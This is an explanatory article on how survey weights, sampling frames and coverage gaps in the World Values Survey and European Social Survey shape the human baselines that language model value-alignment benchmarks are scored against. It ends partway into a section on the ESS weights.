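# Whose population value benchmarks measure: survey weights and sampling frames

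## Target populations, sampling frames and survey weights

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. To find out whose opinions and values a model reproduces, researchers often give it questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those that people gave. A standardised test of this kind is called a benchmark. Much of the human data comes from the World Values Survey, which interviews people around the world, and the European Social Survey, which does the same across Europe. A benchmark usually produces an alignment score, which measures how close the model's answers are to those of a chosen human group. Measured bias is the difference in these scores between groups or countries, or the model's distance from a chosen human average.

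The human figures in the comparison are estimates, based on perhaps one or two thousand interviews per country. They depend on who could have been selected, who agreed to answer, and how much each answer counts. Two researchers using the same data file and the same model can get different scores if only one of them applies the survey's weights.

### From a thousand interviews to a country

Every survey has a target population, the people its results should describe. For many social surveys, this is all adults living in a country's private households. If researchers could draw 1,000 of those adults at random, and half of them agreed with a statement, the standard error of that 50% would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000}$, or about 1.6 percentage points. The true share would lie within about three points of the estimate in 95 samples out of 100. The size of the country has little effect on this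 error, so 1,000 interviews give about the same precision in India as in Estonia.

A sampling frame is the list or procedure that supplies the candidates for random selection, such as a population register or a set of addresses. The frame and the rules of the draw together determine each person's selection probability. In *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, a review of how national statistical offices work, Haziza and Beaumont (2017) start from the condition that this probability is above zero for every member of the population, but add that surveys often break it. Members of the target population who have no chance of selection form a coverage gap. In a survey of private households, this gap includes a family whose house was built after the address list was compiled, but not prisoners, who are outside the target population.

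Nonresponse is a separate problem. Some of the people selected refuse, and interviewers never reach others. These people did have a chance of selection, and the survey organisation usually knows something about them, if only their region, so it can adjust at least partly for their absence.

Most national surveys select people in stages, typically drawing districts first, then households within them, then one adult per household. A person's selection probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Once a household is in the sample, an adult who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while one who lives with two other adults has a one in three chance. Without correction, the sample will overrepresent people who live alone.

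### Four kinds of weight

A weight is a number attached to a respondent that sets how much that person's answer counts. With weights $w_i$ for respondents $i = 1, \dots, n$, the weighted share choosing answer $a$ is

$$\hat p_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$ equals 1 if respondent $i$ chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. If every weight is the same, this reduces to a simple count. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so analysts often scale them to average 1.

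A design weight is proportional to one divided by the selection probability. In the household example, the adult who lives with two others gets three times the weight of the adult who lives alone. If everyone selected took part, these weights would remove the bias caused by unequal selection probabilities, but some people do not take part. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes how this affects some telephone surveys that weight each respondent by the number of adults in the household. These weights correctly account for selection within the household, but the weighted sample contains too many people from large households, presumably because somebody is more often at home there. Weights close to the square root of the number of adults fit the population better.

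A post-stratification weight makes the sample match known population shares, for example by age, gender, education and region. For someone in group $j$, which has $N_j$ of the population's $N$ members and $n_j$ of the sample's $n$, the weight is the population share over the sample share:

$$w_j = \frac{N_j / N}{n_j / n}.$$

If the sample already has design weights, the sample share in the denominator is calculated using those weights. A census often gives separate totals for age and for education, but not the number of people in each combination. Statisticians then adjust the weights to match one set of totals and then the other, repeating until the weighted sample matches both. This is called raking.

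A post-stratification weight is a property of the whole survey, not just the respondent, because its formula includes the sample share, which depends on who happened to answer. Seven CBS polls in the week before the 1988 US presidential election had identical designs and the same target population. Gelman reports that the factor for men, relative to 1 for women, still ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each sample had a different mix of men and women.

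The remaining two kinds of weight matter only when researchers combine countries. A population-size weight makes each country count in proportion to its population. An equal-country weight makes every country count the same, whatever its population or sample size. According to *Weights of survey data*, a guide from the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives (CESSDA), the design or post-stratification weight is enough for studying one country or several side by side, but a single figure for a group of countries also needs the population-size weight.

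### What happens without the weights

Suppose the weights average 1. Write $\bar y$ for the plain mean of the answers, coded 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, and $\bar y_w$ for the weighted mean. Then

$$\bar y_w - \bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(y_i - \bar y) = \operatorname{Cov}(w, y).$$

The middle step holds because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, so subtracting the constant $\bar y$ from every answer changes nothing. The gap between the weighted and unweighted results is therefore exactly the covariance between weight and answer. If people with large weights answer just as people with small weights do, the covariance is zero and dropping the weights does not change the estimate. Haziza and Beaumont derive the counterpart for repeated sampling, where the bias of an unweighted total grows with the correlation between the answer and the selection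 probability and is zero when that correlation is zero.

In a hypothetical country, one fifth of adults live in towns, but half of a survey's 1,000 interviews take place there because towns are cheap to reach.

| | Population share | Sample share | Weight | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 70% |
| Rural | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 30% |

The unweighted share who agree is 50%. The weighted share is $0.2 \times 70\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 38\%$. The covariance between weight and agreement accounts for the full 12-point difference. Urban people have weights 0.6 below average and agreement 20 points above it, while rural people have weights 0.6 above average and agreement 20 points below it, so the product is $-0.6 \times 0.2 = -0.12$ for both groups. A model that agrees half the time matches the unweighted share exactly but is 12 points off the weighted one. A second model that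 agrees 38% of the time would therefore rank below the first without weights and above it with them.

Real gaps can be larger or smaller than this. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American household survey, oversampled low-income families. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013) use its data to estimate the 1967 US poverty rate and get 26% without weights and 12% with them. The official figure was 13%. CESSDA shows a smaller gap in Czech data from the European Social Survey, where design weights alone lower the share of people who never use the internet from 10.8% to 8.2%.

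Weighting has a price in precision, because the estimate leans on fewer people. The design effect is the factor by which a sample design or its weights inflate the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard formula for the part due to unequal weights, which *weightflow* (2026), a paper on weighting software, writes out together with the effective sample size:

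$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \text{deff} = \frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} = 1 + \text{CV}^2(w).$$

Here CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. In the invented country the weights have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the design effect is $1 + 0.36 = 1.36$ and the effective sample size of the 1,000 interviews is about 735. Clustering interviews in a few districts usually reduces precision further, which this formula leaves out.

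Kish's formula assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the answer, as *balance* (2023), which documents a Python weighting package, notes. Its effective sample size of 735 is right for a question on which town and country agree. For the question in the table, where they differ sharply and the survey fixed the two halves of the sample in advance, a direct calculation gives about 825. Kish's formula is a rule of thumb for the whole questionnaire and can underestimate the effective sample size for the questions that most need weighting.

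In *The Global Representativeness Index*, which proposes a measure of how well samples match populations, Hadfield and Konya (2026) stress that interviewing too few people in a group reduces precision far more than interviewing too many. If the invented survey had reached only 100 rural people among its 1,000 respondents, each would have carried a weight of 8, the design effect would have been 6.4, and the effective sample size would have been about 155. With 900 rural people and 100 urban ones, the effective sample size would have been 900.

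A survey's design effect limits how much dropping the weights can change the result of any single yes-or-no question. When the weights average 1, the difference between the weighted and unweighted shares is the covariance between the weights and the answers, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, and that of the weights is $\sqrt{\text{deff} - 1}$. The two shares can therefore differ by at most 30 points when the design effect is 1.36, and by at most 10 points when it is 1.04.

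### From survey answers to an alignment score

To score a model, researchers first calculate the share of people who chose each answer option for each survey question. They then obtain the model's shares for the same options by reading the probabilities it assigns to the option labels, asking the question many times and counting the replies, or asking the model to state percentages. Next they compute a distance between the two sets of shares, average it over the questions, and often subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means closer agreement.

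Two distances between answer distributions are common. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves along the answer scale. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average information divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it does not depend on the order of the options. For the model that agrees half the time in the invented country, applying the weights raises the Wasserstein distance from 0 to 0.12 and the Jensen-Shannon distance from 0 to about 0.10.

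Survey weights affect only the human shares in this procedure, and the final score doesn't show whether they were used. Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that a comparison with unweighted respondents targets those respondents, or a model of them, while a comparison with weighted estimates can target the population if the survey's adjustments are sound. They ask for human benchmarks to be reported with their population, weighting and precision.

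Weighting affects subgroup scores less. Everyone in the same post-stratification group gets the same adjustment, so researchers who score the two groups separately will find that the model agrees with 70% of urban people and 30% of rural people, with or without the weights in the table. Weighting still matters for characteristics that vary within a group. For instance, the urban respondents may include too many graduates.

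### Where the population can change

When the mix of respondents within a country differs from the mix of residents and the analyst does not correct for the difference, the score describes a population other than the target. The unweighted 50% in the example would be accurate for a country that is half urban, but the target country is not.

Between countries, the shift comes from the rule for combining national results. If $\hat p_k$ is the share in country $k$, the combined share is

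$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_k c_k \, \hat p_k}{\sum_k c_k},$$

and everything depends on $c_k$. Let the invented country have 80 million adults, 1,000 interviews and its weighted 38%. Give it a neighbour with 5 million adults, 2,000 interviews and 70% agreement. Population-size weights put the joint figure at 40%, which describes the 85 million people of the two countries. Equal-country weights put it at 54%, which describes the average country and no body of people at all. Pooling the interviews with no country weight makes $c_k$ the number of interviews and gives 59%, a figure that reflects how much fieldwork each country paid for. An analyst can apply every within-country weight correctly and still land on any of the three.

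Finally, the sampling frame may leave out some people entirely. Suppose a tenth of the invented country's adults live in settlements missing from the frame, and 80% of them agree. The true national share is then $0.9 \times 38\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 42.2\%$. Adding more interviews from the same frame won't correct the survey's estimate of 38%. In general, the error equals the missing fraction times the difference in opinion between covered and missing people, and the survey contains no information about that difference.

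Weighting multiplies the answers of people who responded, so it cannot correct for a group with no respondents, as Hadfield and Konya note. Post-stratification can make such a gap hard to see. If the census counts people in rural settlements that the sample missed, the analyst can raise the weights of other rural respondents until the rural total is right. The demographic table then looks complete, but it includes no opinions from the missing settlements. According to Kaminska (2020), *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data*, weighting fully corrects the characteristics used in the weighting, but it helps other answers only to the extent that they correlate with those characteristics. For a benchmark of "global" opinion, the gap includes entire countries, and no complete sampling frame exists for the world's population.

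### The debate on when to weight

Statisticians have argued for decades about survey weights, but much of the disagreement concerns purposes other than describing a population. Solon and colleagues (2015) separate descriptive statistics from estimates of cause and effect. For descriptive statistics, they say researchers should weight whenever the sample would otherwise fail to represent the target population, a point they call "not at all controversial" in the working paper. For estimates of cause and effect, the question is harder. They reanalyze studies of whether laws permitting divorce without mutual consent raised divorce rates in American states. Earlier researchers had weighted each state by its population to gain precision, but for the first eight years after such a law, the standard errors were about half as large without those weights. Weighting by population also does not, in general,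 recover the population's average effect when the effect differs from place to place.

Both parts of this argument apply to benchmarks. A claim that a model is 12 points away from a country's adults is descriptive, so the case for weights is clear. Regressing alignment scores on national income to explain why models do worse in some countries is like the divorce studies, and weighting countries by population may only add noise.

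Even for description, weighting improves an estimate only if it removes more error from bias than it adds from variance. Haziza and Beaumont simulated a population of 1,000 in which some members had much higher selection probabilities than others, and drew 10,000 samples of 50. Counting bias and variance together, the unweighted estimate did better when the correlation between selection probability and outcome was below 0.4, and the weighted one did better from 0.5 upwards. Samples this small favour the unweighted estimate, because variance shrinks as a sample grows and bias does not. In the invented survey, which has a design effect of 1.36 and 1,000 interviews, weighting reduces the total error on a question near 50% once it removes a bias of more than about one percentage point. With 50 interviews, the threshold would be about four points.

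Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, studied weights that correct for nonresponse and object to treating Kish's formula as a general measure of how much weighting increases variance. If the characteristics used to build the weights predict who responds but not what people answer, the weights add variance, as the formula implies, and remove no bias. If the characteristics predict the answers, weighting tends to reduce variance, and it also reduces bias when they predict response as well. They advise choosing weighting variables mainly for how well they predict the answers.

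Gelman opened the best-known round of the argument by writing "Survey weighting is a mess." Gelman objected to the arbitrary choices involved, such as which characteristics and combinations of them to include, which small groups to merge, and where to cap extreme weights. In Gelman's example, a New York City survey from 1999 and 2001, the share of adults in good or excellent health rose by 3.4 points in the weighted averages but by 6.6 points in a regression that controlled for the characteristics used in the weights. Gelman found the weighted figure more believable because the team had designed the weights to estimate citywide averages, but wanted a method that would not force a choice between the two. Gelman proposed predicting the answer in every demographic group with a multilevel regression, which estimates small groups partly from data on the others, and then averaging the predictions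 according to each group's share of the population. In a simple version, this amounts to pulling each post-stratification weight part of the way towards 1, most strongly for groups with few respondents.

Other statisticians replied in the same journal. One, in *Comment* (2007), denied that weighting is a mess and argued that many people expect too much of the weights and should first decide which of several conflicting goals the weights should serve. In *Rejoinder*, Gelman (2007) conceded that regression modelling is also a mess by the same standard, though a more comfortable one. The dispute was over how to adjust a sample to match its population. Gelman's alternative still requires knowing the population's true composition, and it does not justify counting every respondent equally in a sample known to be lopsided.

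This issue arises for each of the hundreds of questions in a benchmark, because the survey has one set of weights and their covariance with the answer differs from question to question. Solon and colleagues often recommend reporting weighted and unweighted estimates together, since a large difference between them is informative. Reporting both takes little extra work for a benchmark, because only the human response shares need recomputing and the model's answers stay the same.

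## Whom the World Values Survey interviews

The World Values Survey began in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study, and its researchers have since worked in more than 120 societies, collecting data in rounds called waves. Wave 7, the latest with published data, is labeled 2017–2022, although the last interviews took place in 2023. It has 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from GESIS, the German social science archive.

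A separate team in each country chooses the sampling frame and runs the interviews under common rules. The teams differ widely in the lists they can sample from, their budgets and their security conditions. A benchmark that compares a model with "people in Guatemala" and "people in New Zealand" therefore relies on two very different kinds of sample.

### The rules for every country

*World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, documents the latest release. It defines the target population as people aged 18 or over who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, "regardless of their nationality, citizenship or language". It sets no upper age limit, and survey teams may include people aged 16 or 17 in countries where people of that age can vote.

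The rules set a minimum effective sample size of 1,000 for countries with fewer than 2 million people and 1,200 for larger ones. Very large and diverse countries, such as China, Russia and the United States, need at least 1,500. Each team describes its sampling frame, selection stages and selection probabilities on a form, which the survey's Scientific Advisory Committee reviews before fieldwork. Haerpfer and colleagues list only three countries that planned samples below the minimum: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

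The country reports suggest that more fell short. The teams in Guatemala, Lebanon, Myanmar, New Zealand and South Korea all planned 1,200 actual interviews, which meets the rule only if the design effect is no higher than 1. That is unlikely where interviewers work in clusters, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Interviewing $b$ people per cluster multiplies the variance by roughly

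$$1 + (b - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike people in the same cluster are. In Myanmar $b$ was 12. If $\rho$ were 0.05 for some question, the factor would be 1.55 and the 1,200 interviews would be worth about 770. The Myanmar team reported a design effect of 1.02, but calculated it from the weights alone and warned that clustering would increase the error. The American team conducted 2,596 interviews with a design effect of 1.77, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,467, just below the required 1,500.

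Interviewers in most countries asked the questions face to face. Canada and the Netherlands used web questionnaires, and teams in several other places, including Australia, Great Britain and the United States, combined methods. The latest release's list of exceptions omits New Zealand, where the team sent the questionnaire by post. It also omits Japan, which the documentation of release 3.0 listed as a web and postal survey. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than on a form, so the survey method could explain part of any difference between New Zealand and Myanmar on a sensitive question. Weighting respondents by age or region does not remove this effect.

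Each team must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the country's population speaks. Teams may translate it into more languages, but if they don't, speakers of smaller languages have to answer in another language or drop out of the survey. The rule is weakest in countries with many languages, such as India, where Hindi was the only mother tongue above 15% in the 2011 census.

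### Four national samples

The samples from the United States, Myanmar, New Zealand and Guatemala show how far apart the national designs are.

| | United States, 2017 | Myanmar, 2020 | New Zealand, 2019 | Guatemala, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents came from | A standing panel of recruited households | Census areas, then a random route | The electoral roll | Markets, workplaces, campuses and squares |
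| Mode | Web and telephone | Face to face | Post | Face to face |
| Interviews | 2,596 | 1,200 | 1,200 planned | 1,200 |
| Response rate | 15.7% | 70.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Known coverage gap | None named | Four states with 9% of adults | Residents who are neither citizens nor permanent residents | The most remote towns |

The American respondents belonged to AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the research organisation NORC. According to the World Values Survey (2017) summary of this fieldwork, about 34.4% of the households that NORC approached had joined the panel, 94.7% of those were still available, and 48.3% of the panel members selected for this survey completed it. Multiplying the three gives an overall response rate of 15.7%.

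Before weighting, 39% of the American respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% of the population, and only 5.5% had not finished high school, compared with 11.7%. The weights bring both figures close to the population's, but they don't do the same for income. Households earning $125,000 or more make up 22.2% of the population but only 11.4% of the sample before weighting and 11.9% after. Weighting also slightly raises the share earning less than $30,000, from 25.6% to 26.5%, although the population figure is 20.3%. Scoring a model against the weighted American data therefore compares it with a group that has too few high earners.

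According to the World Values Survey's *Wave 7* technical report, the Myanmar team used the 2014 census to draw 37 townships with probability proportional to population, and then 100 urban wards and villages within them. Interviewers started at an assigned landmark, such as a school or a pagoda, and called at every third household, where they used a random table to pick one adult. Odd-numbered questionnaires went to men and even-numbered ones to women. This worked as a quota and produced a sample of 601 men and 599 women.

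When a household refused, or nobody was at home after three attempts, the interviewer continued along the route to a replacement. This keeps the number of interviews on target but replaces people who are rarely at home with people who are easier to find. The 70.9% response rate counts 171 households with no eligible member as failures, and excluding them would raise it to 79%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the American rate of 15.7%, which also includes losses from when NORC recruited the panel.

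New Zealand has the simplest design. According to the World Values Survey report on the country, the team drew names at regular intervals from the electoral roll, which the law requires all citizens and permanent residents to join. Because the sample has no clusters of neighbours, it avoids the loss of precision seen in Myanmar. The roll leaves out temporary residents, whom the survey's own definition includes. The team contacted people up to four times and expected to get too many older respondents and too few younger ones.

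In Guatemala the team used opportunity sampling, which the World Values Survey report calls "the preferred sampling technique", instead of drawing a random sample. The team lacked the money to reach the most remote towns, so it sent social work students to markets in urban centres on market days, when villagers come in to trade. The students also approached people in public squares, institutions and universities. The team matched the sample's urban and rural shares to each department's population.

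This method reaches some rural people whom the team could not have visited at home. But nobody knows how likely any given Guatemalan was to be chosen, so nobody can calculate a true design weight. People who are ill or who stay at home to care for others had little chance of selection. In the report's table, the sample matches the census exactly by sex and age, but the age figures can't describe a sample of adults, because the three age groups cover everyone 18 and over yet add up to only 55.3% in both the survey and census columns.

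### People and places left out within countries

The survey leaves some people out because its definition of the target population excludes them. The Russian team, for example, excluded prisons, military settlements, hospitals and hotels, according to the World Values Survey report on Russia. A benchmark described as representing "all adults" still omits the people who live in these places.

Other absences are true coverage gaps, and the largest tend to follow political conflict. The Myanmar team excluded the states of Kachin, Kayah and Chin from the start, citing safety, cost and their small populations. It had planned to include Rakhine, but replaced it with another region towards the end of fieldwork because of fighting between the national army and a local one. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) shows that the 2018 survey in China covered 29 provincial units with 98% of the population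 and left out Tibet and Xinjiang. Coverage was 85% in 2007 and 92% in 2012.

In Lebanon, the survey team's list included 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. According to the World Values Survey report, the missing households are in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. Those suburbs are largely Shia, so the missing households probably differ from the rest on questions about religion and politics. The team also sampled only Lebanese citizens, although the country has a very large refugee population. Within households, it listed members over 21, although the survey's minimum age is 18.

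In China, even a 50-percentage-point difference in opinion between the 2% missing from the sample and everyone else would change the national share by only one point. In Myanmar, where the sample misses 9% of adults, a 30-point difference would change it by almost three. These gaps therefore have a limited effect on a score for the whole country. But because the samples do not reach Tibet, Xinjiang or Rakhine, they cannot support any claim about the values of people there.

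Teams also decide which territory to sample, and governments dispute some of those boundaries. The Russian sample includes Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. The South Korean team left out the island of Jeju because of its small population, according to the World Values Survey report. Interviewers in South Korea could also meet respondents in the street or a café, since people were reluctant to let them into their homes.

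Language barriers seem to have prevented few interviews in Myanmar, where they account for 3 of the 1,692 recorded contacts. This count is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because the excluded states have large linguistic minorities.

The questions also differ between countries. The Myanmar team agreed with the survey's secretariat to drop some that were too sensitive to ask there. The catalogue entry for China lists 348 variables (World Values Survey, 2023), and the entry for Japan lists 397 (World Values Survey, 2023). This difference only suggests that the Chinese team asked fewer of the common questions, because the files also contain country-specific variables. If a benchmark averages a model's distance over whichever questions were answered in each country, the Chinese and Japanese scores may rest on different questions, and the missing ones are likely to be the most politically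 sensitive.

### Countries left out

The countries in the World Values Survey data vary by release. Release 3.0 of wave 7, from 2022, covers 57 countries and territories and has no data for India. Release 6.0 covers 66. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, this release closed the wave in April 2024 and added Uzbekistan and India, where the interviews took place in 2023.

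By the United Nations' population estimates for 2020, the countries in release 3.0 hold about 61% of the world's people and those in release 6.0 about 80%. India accounts for nearly 18 of the roughly 19 percentage points of difference. Both figures count each country's whole population, including children and people in excluded regions. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an article from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives a higher figure of 94.5%, but it combines all seven waves since 1981.

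The remaining fifth is concentrated in a few regions. Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are the only sub-Saharan African countries in wave 7, and about a third of the region's people live in them. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and South Africa are absent, as are Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Afghanistan.

France, Italy, Spain and Poland are also missing, but for a different reason. The European Values Study and World Values Survey's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* explains that the two organisations divided the work, and the World Values Survey took the countries outside Europe. Researchers can fill most of the European gap by using the joint file, which covers 92 countries and territories, but that file has only 231 variables, compared with 613 in the World Values Survey's own file.

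Wave 7 is still the latest wave in the download menu on World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page, and newer data are some way off. Wave 8 began in January 2024, and University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* gives its planned period as 2024–2026. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond reports that interviewers worked in South Africa from October to December 2024, and puts the end of the wave as late as 2028. The American interviews in wave 7 date from April and May 2017, so a benchmark that tests a model in late 2026 compares it with answers Americans gave more than nine years earlier.

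### The weights in the data file

The wave 7 file has three weight variables. W_WEIGHT, the national weight, adjusts the mix of people within a country and can differ between respondents. S018 is an equal-country weight that scales every country to 1,000 respondents. PWGHT is a population-size weight.

The weight S018 has the same value for every respondent in a country. It is 0.7955 for all 1,257 Romanian respondents, according to the World Values Survey (2024) catalogue, and 0.6545 for all 1,528 German respondents, according to the World Values Survey (2023) entry. Both values are 1,000 divided by the sample size. A constant cancels out of a weighted share, so applying S018 alone to one country gives exactly the unweighted result. If the Romanian sample had too many graduates, S018 would not correct for it.

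To adjust the mix of respondents and also give every country the same total, a researcher has to multiply S018 by the national weight. The product adds up to 1,000 only if the national weights average 1. A version that works on any scale is

$$w_i^{*} = 1000 \times \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_i$ is respondent $i$'s national weight and the sum covers that person's country. The scale can matter in practice. The Myanmar team's own file had weights that added up to 30,156, the number of adults in thousands.

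Analysis code written for older data can weight wave 7 incorrectly. The World Values Survey (2013) catalogue lists s018 values from 0.0005 to 14.95 in the file for 1981–2008. If these were country constants like those of wave 7, the smallest would require a sample of almost 2 million people and the largest a sample of 67. The old variable must therefore have varied between respondents, presumably because it already included the national weight. A script that used s018 alone may have been correct for that file, but it would omit the national weights without warning when run on wave 7.

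PWGHT is also constant within each country examined here. The German value in the World Values Survey (2023) catalogue is 54,096.86. Multiplying it by the 1,528 respondents gives 82.66 million. The same calculation for Romania, using the World Values Survey (2024) entry, gives 19.59 million. The table shows how each choice affects a pooled sample of the two countries.

| Weights used | Germany's total relative to Romania's | Mix of people within each country |
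|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 1 | As interviewed |
| S018 | 1 to 1 | As interviewed |
| S018 × W_WEIGHT | 1 to 1 | Adjusted |
| PWGHT | 4.2 to 1 | As interviewed |
| PWGHT × W_WEIGHT | 4.2 to 1 | Adjusted |

(The rows with W_WEIGHT assume that it averages 1 in each country.)

These totals count whole populations, although the survey interviews almost only adults. Countries with a high share of children therefore get more influence than their number of adults would justify. Adults make up about 66% of the population in Myanmar and about 84% in Germany, so this scaling favours Myanmar over Germany by roughly a quarter. For China, multiplying the World Values Survey (2023) value of 458,827.41 by 3,036 respondents gives 1.393 billion, the population of the entire mainland. The respondents from the 29 surveyed provincial units therefore also stand in for Tibet and Xinjiang.

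National teams weight their survey data differently. The Myanmar team divided the adult population of each combination of region, sex and urban or rural residence by the number of interviews in that group. A rural woman interviewed in the capital territory, Nay Pyi Taw, therefore represents about 44,000 adults, and one in Tanintharyi about 15,000. These weights don't adjust for age or education. Their design effect is only 1.02, so they can change the result of a yes-or-no question by at most about seven percentage points. The weighted American sample matches the population on age, sex and the largest racial groups, and comes close on education. The Guatemalan and Russian reports state only that the teams applied weights "when necessary". Benchmarks that use "weighted" World Values Survey data therefore correct for different things in different countries.

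### Disputes over comparability

The survey's rules allow some of these differences. Its documentation for Romania, in the World Values Survey catalogue, describes a full probability sample as "preferable", not as required. Yet the description of the whole dataset lists only probability designs and calls the samples nationally representative, which does not fit the Guatemalan sample. The national teams give practical reasons for their departures, such as cost in Guatemala and New Zealand or armed conflict in Myanmar. These are good reasons to accept a weaker sample rather than none, but its results are still less reliable than those from a random draw.

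Political scientists have concentrated on whether the questions measure the same thing everywhere, a problem that even perfect samples would not solve. Researchers combine several questions into indices, such as the scale from "survival" to "self-expression" values. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwight Woods tested statistically whether the answers within such indices are related to each other in the same way in each country. They found that this holds mainly among advanced postindustrial democracies, and concluded that the indices are a poor basis for comparing other countries.

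Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, two of the survey's leading researchers, replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that this test applies the wrong standard. In their view, a national average can be valid even if individuals' answers to the underlying questions correlate differently in different countries. They judge an index by whether its national averages relate to other features of societies, such as democracy, as theory predicts.

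Their defence supports placing a model among national averages, provided the model's answers can be read in the same way as a country's. It gives much less support to comparing a model with individual respondents or with groups inside a country, where the structure of people's answers is in dispute. A benchmark that compares answers one question at a time avoids the argument about indices, but it still relies on a translated question meaning the same to a respondent in Yangon as to one in Auckland.

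## How the European Social Survey samples and weights

The European Social Survey has questioned people across Europe roughly every two years since 2002. National teams run the fieldwork, as they do for the World Values Survey, but under much stricter sampling rules. These rules ban several methods that World Values Survey teams used in Myanmar and Guatemala, and require every team to record each respondent's selection probability so that researchers can calculate a true design weight.

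### The sampling rules

The European Social Survey (2022) guidelines for Round 11 define the target population as everyone aged 15 or over who lives in a private dwelling in the country, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. This includes students in shared flats but excludes people living in college dormitories, nursing homes, barracks or prisons. The World Values Survey usually starts at age 18, so the two surveys cover slightly different populations even in the same country.

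Teams must select people at random at every stage, and everyone in the target population must have some chance of selection. Teams can't use quotas or substitutes, so a willing relative can't replace a selected person who refuses. The guidelines also forbid random routes like the one in Myanmar, because nobody can accurately calculate a dwelling's selection probability and interviewers can easily change the route to suit themselves. Where a country has no usable list of people or addresses, a worker lists every dwelling in some randomly chosen areas, the central office draws dwellings from that list, and someone else does the interviews.

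The minimum effective sample size in Round 11 was 1,500, or 800 in countries with fewer than 2 million people aged 15 or over. Teams predict the design effect before fieldwork by multiplying two factors, one for unequal selection probabilities and one for clustering:

$$\text{deff} = \text{deff}_p \times \text{deff}_c.$$

The clustering factor uses the formula applied to Myanmar above, with a value of $\rho$ estimated from earlier rounds. For most countries, $\rho$ lies between 0.03 and 0.10. *ESS Round 12 Survey Specification* (2024) gives design effects for Round 10 that range from 1 in several countries to nearly 4 in a few. In those few, a team would need about 6,000 interviews to reach an effective sample size of 1,500.

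A panel of sampling experts reviews each country's sample design. The national team first describes its sampling frame, its selection stages and any groups the design misses, and estimates those groups' share of the population. One panel member works with the team on the plan, and two others check it. The team may draw its sample only after the panel approves the plan. After fieldwork, the team deposits a file with the selection probabilities, which the survey's statisticians use to calculate the design weights.

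### From the frame to the respondent

More than half of the participating countries have sampled from population registers in recent rounds. In Switzerland in 2012, the Federal Statistical Office drew 2,907 people directly from its register, according to SWISSUbase's data archive entry *European Social Survey 2012 (Round 6)*. Interviewers then had to find those particular people. Twenty-one were ineligible, and 1,493 of the other 2,886 took part. Everyone on the register had the same chance of selection regardless of household size, so every Swiss respondent has the same design weight.

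Ireland samples from a list of addresses. Its plan for Round 8, which the European Social Survey guidelines use as a worked example, had 480 small areas, ten dwellings in each area, and one person in each dwelling. In the survey's standard design for address lists, the chance of drawing an area is proportional to its number of dwellings. If an area has $N_k$ of the country's $N$ dwellings, a person in a dwelling with $m$ people aged 15 or over has a selection probability of

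$$480\,\frac{N_k}{N} \times \frac{10}{N_k} \times \frac{1}{m} = \frac{4800}{N\,m}.$$

The size of the area cancels out, but the size of the household does not. The design weight is therefore proportional to $m$.

The next table follows from the typical distribution of household sizes in the guidelines, assuming that households of every size respond at the same rate.

| People aged 15+ in the household | Share of unweighted sample | Share of population | Design weight |
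|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 52% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 1.43 |
| 4 to 6 | 8% | 17% | 1.90 to 2.86 |

Without weights, people who live alone have about twice their proper share. A benchmark that ignores the weights would make this error in Ireland but not in Switzerland, so the difference between the model's Irish and Swiss scores would partly reflect the difference in sampling frames.

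The unequal probabilities also make the Irish sample less precise. The Irish plan assumed a design effect of 1.206 from unequal probabilities and 1.445 from clustering, so it required 2,614 interviews to reach an effective sample size of 1,500. An unclustered register sample with equal probabilities needs only 1,500 interviews.

Register samples do not always have equal weights. Germany also samples from registers, but in some rounds it has interviewed extra people in the east, so those respondents need smaller weights. The weights for an address sample are correct only if the interviewer picks a household member at random. The European Social Survey specification reports that samples picked this way tend to contain too many women, which suggests that some interviewers interview whoever is available instead.

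### The four weights

The data file contains four weights. *European Social Survey Round 8 Weighting Strategy* (Lynn and Anghelescu, 2018) describes the first three in detail.

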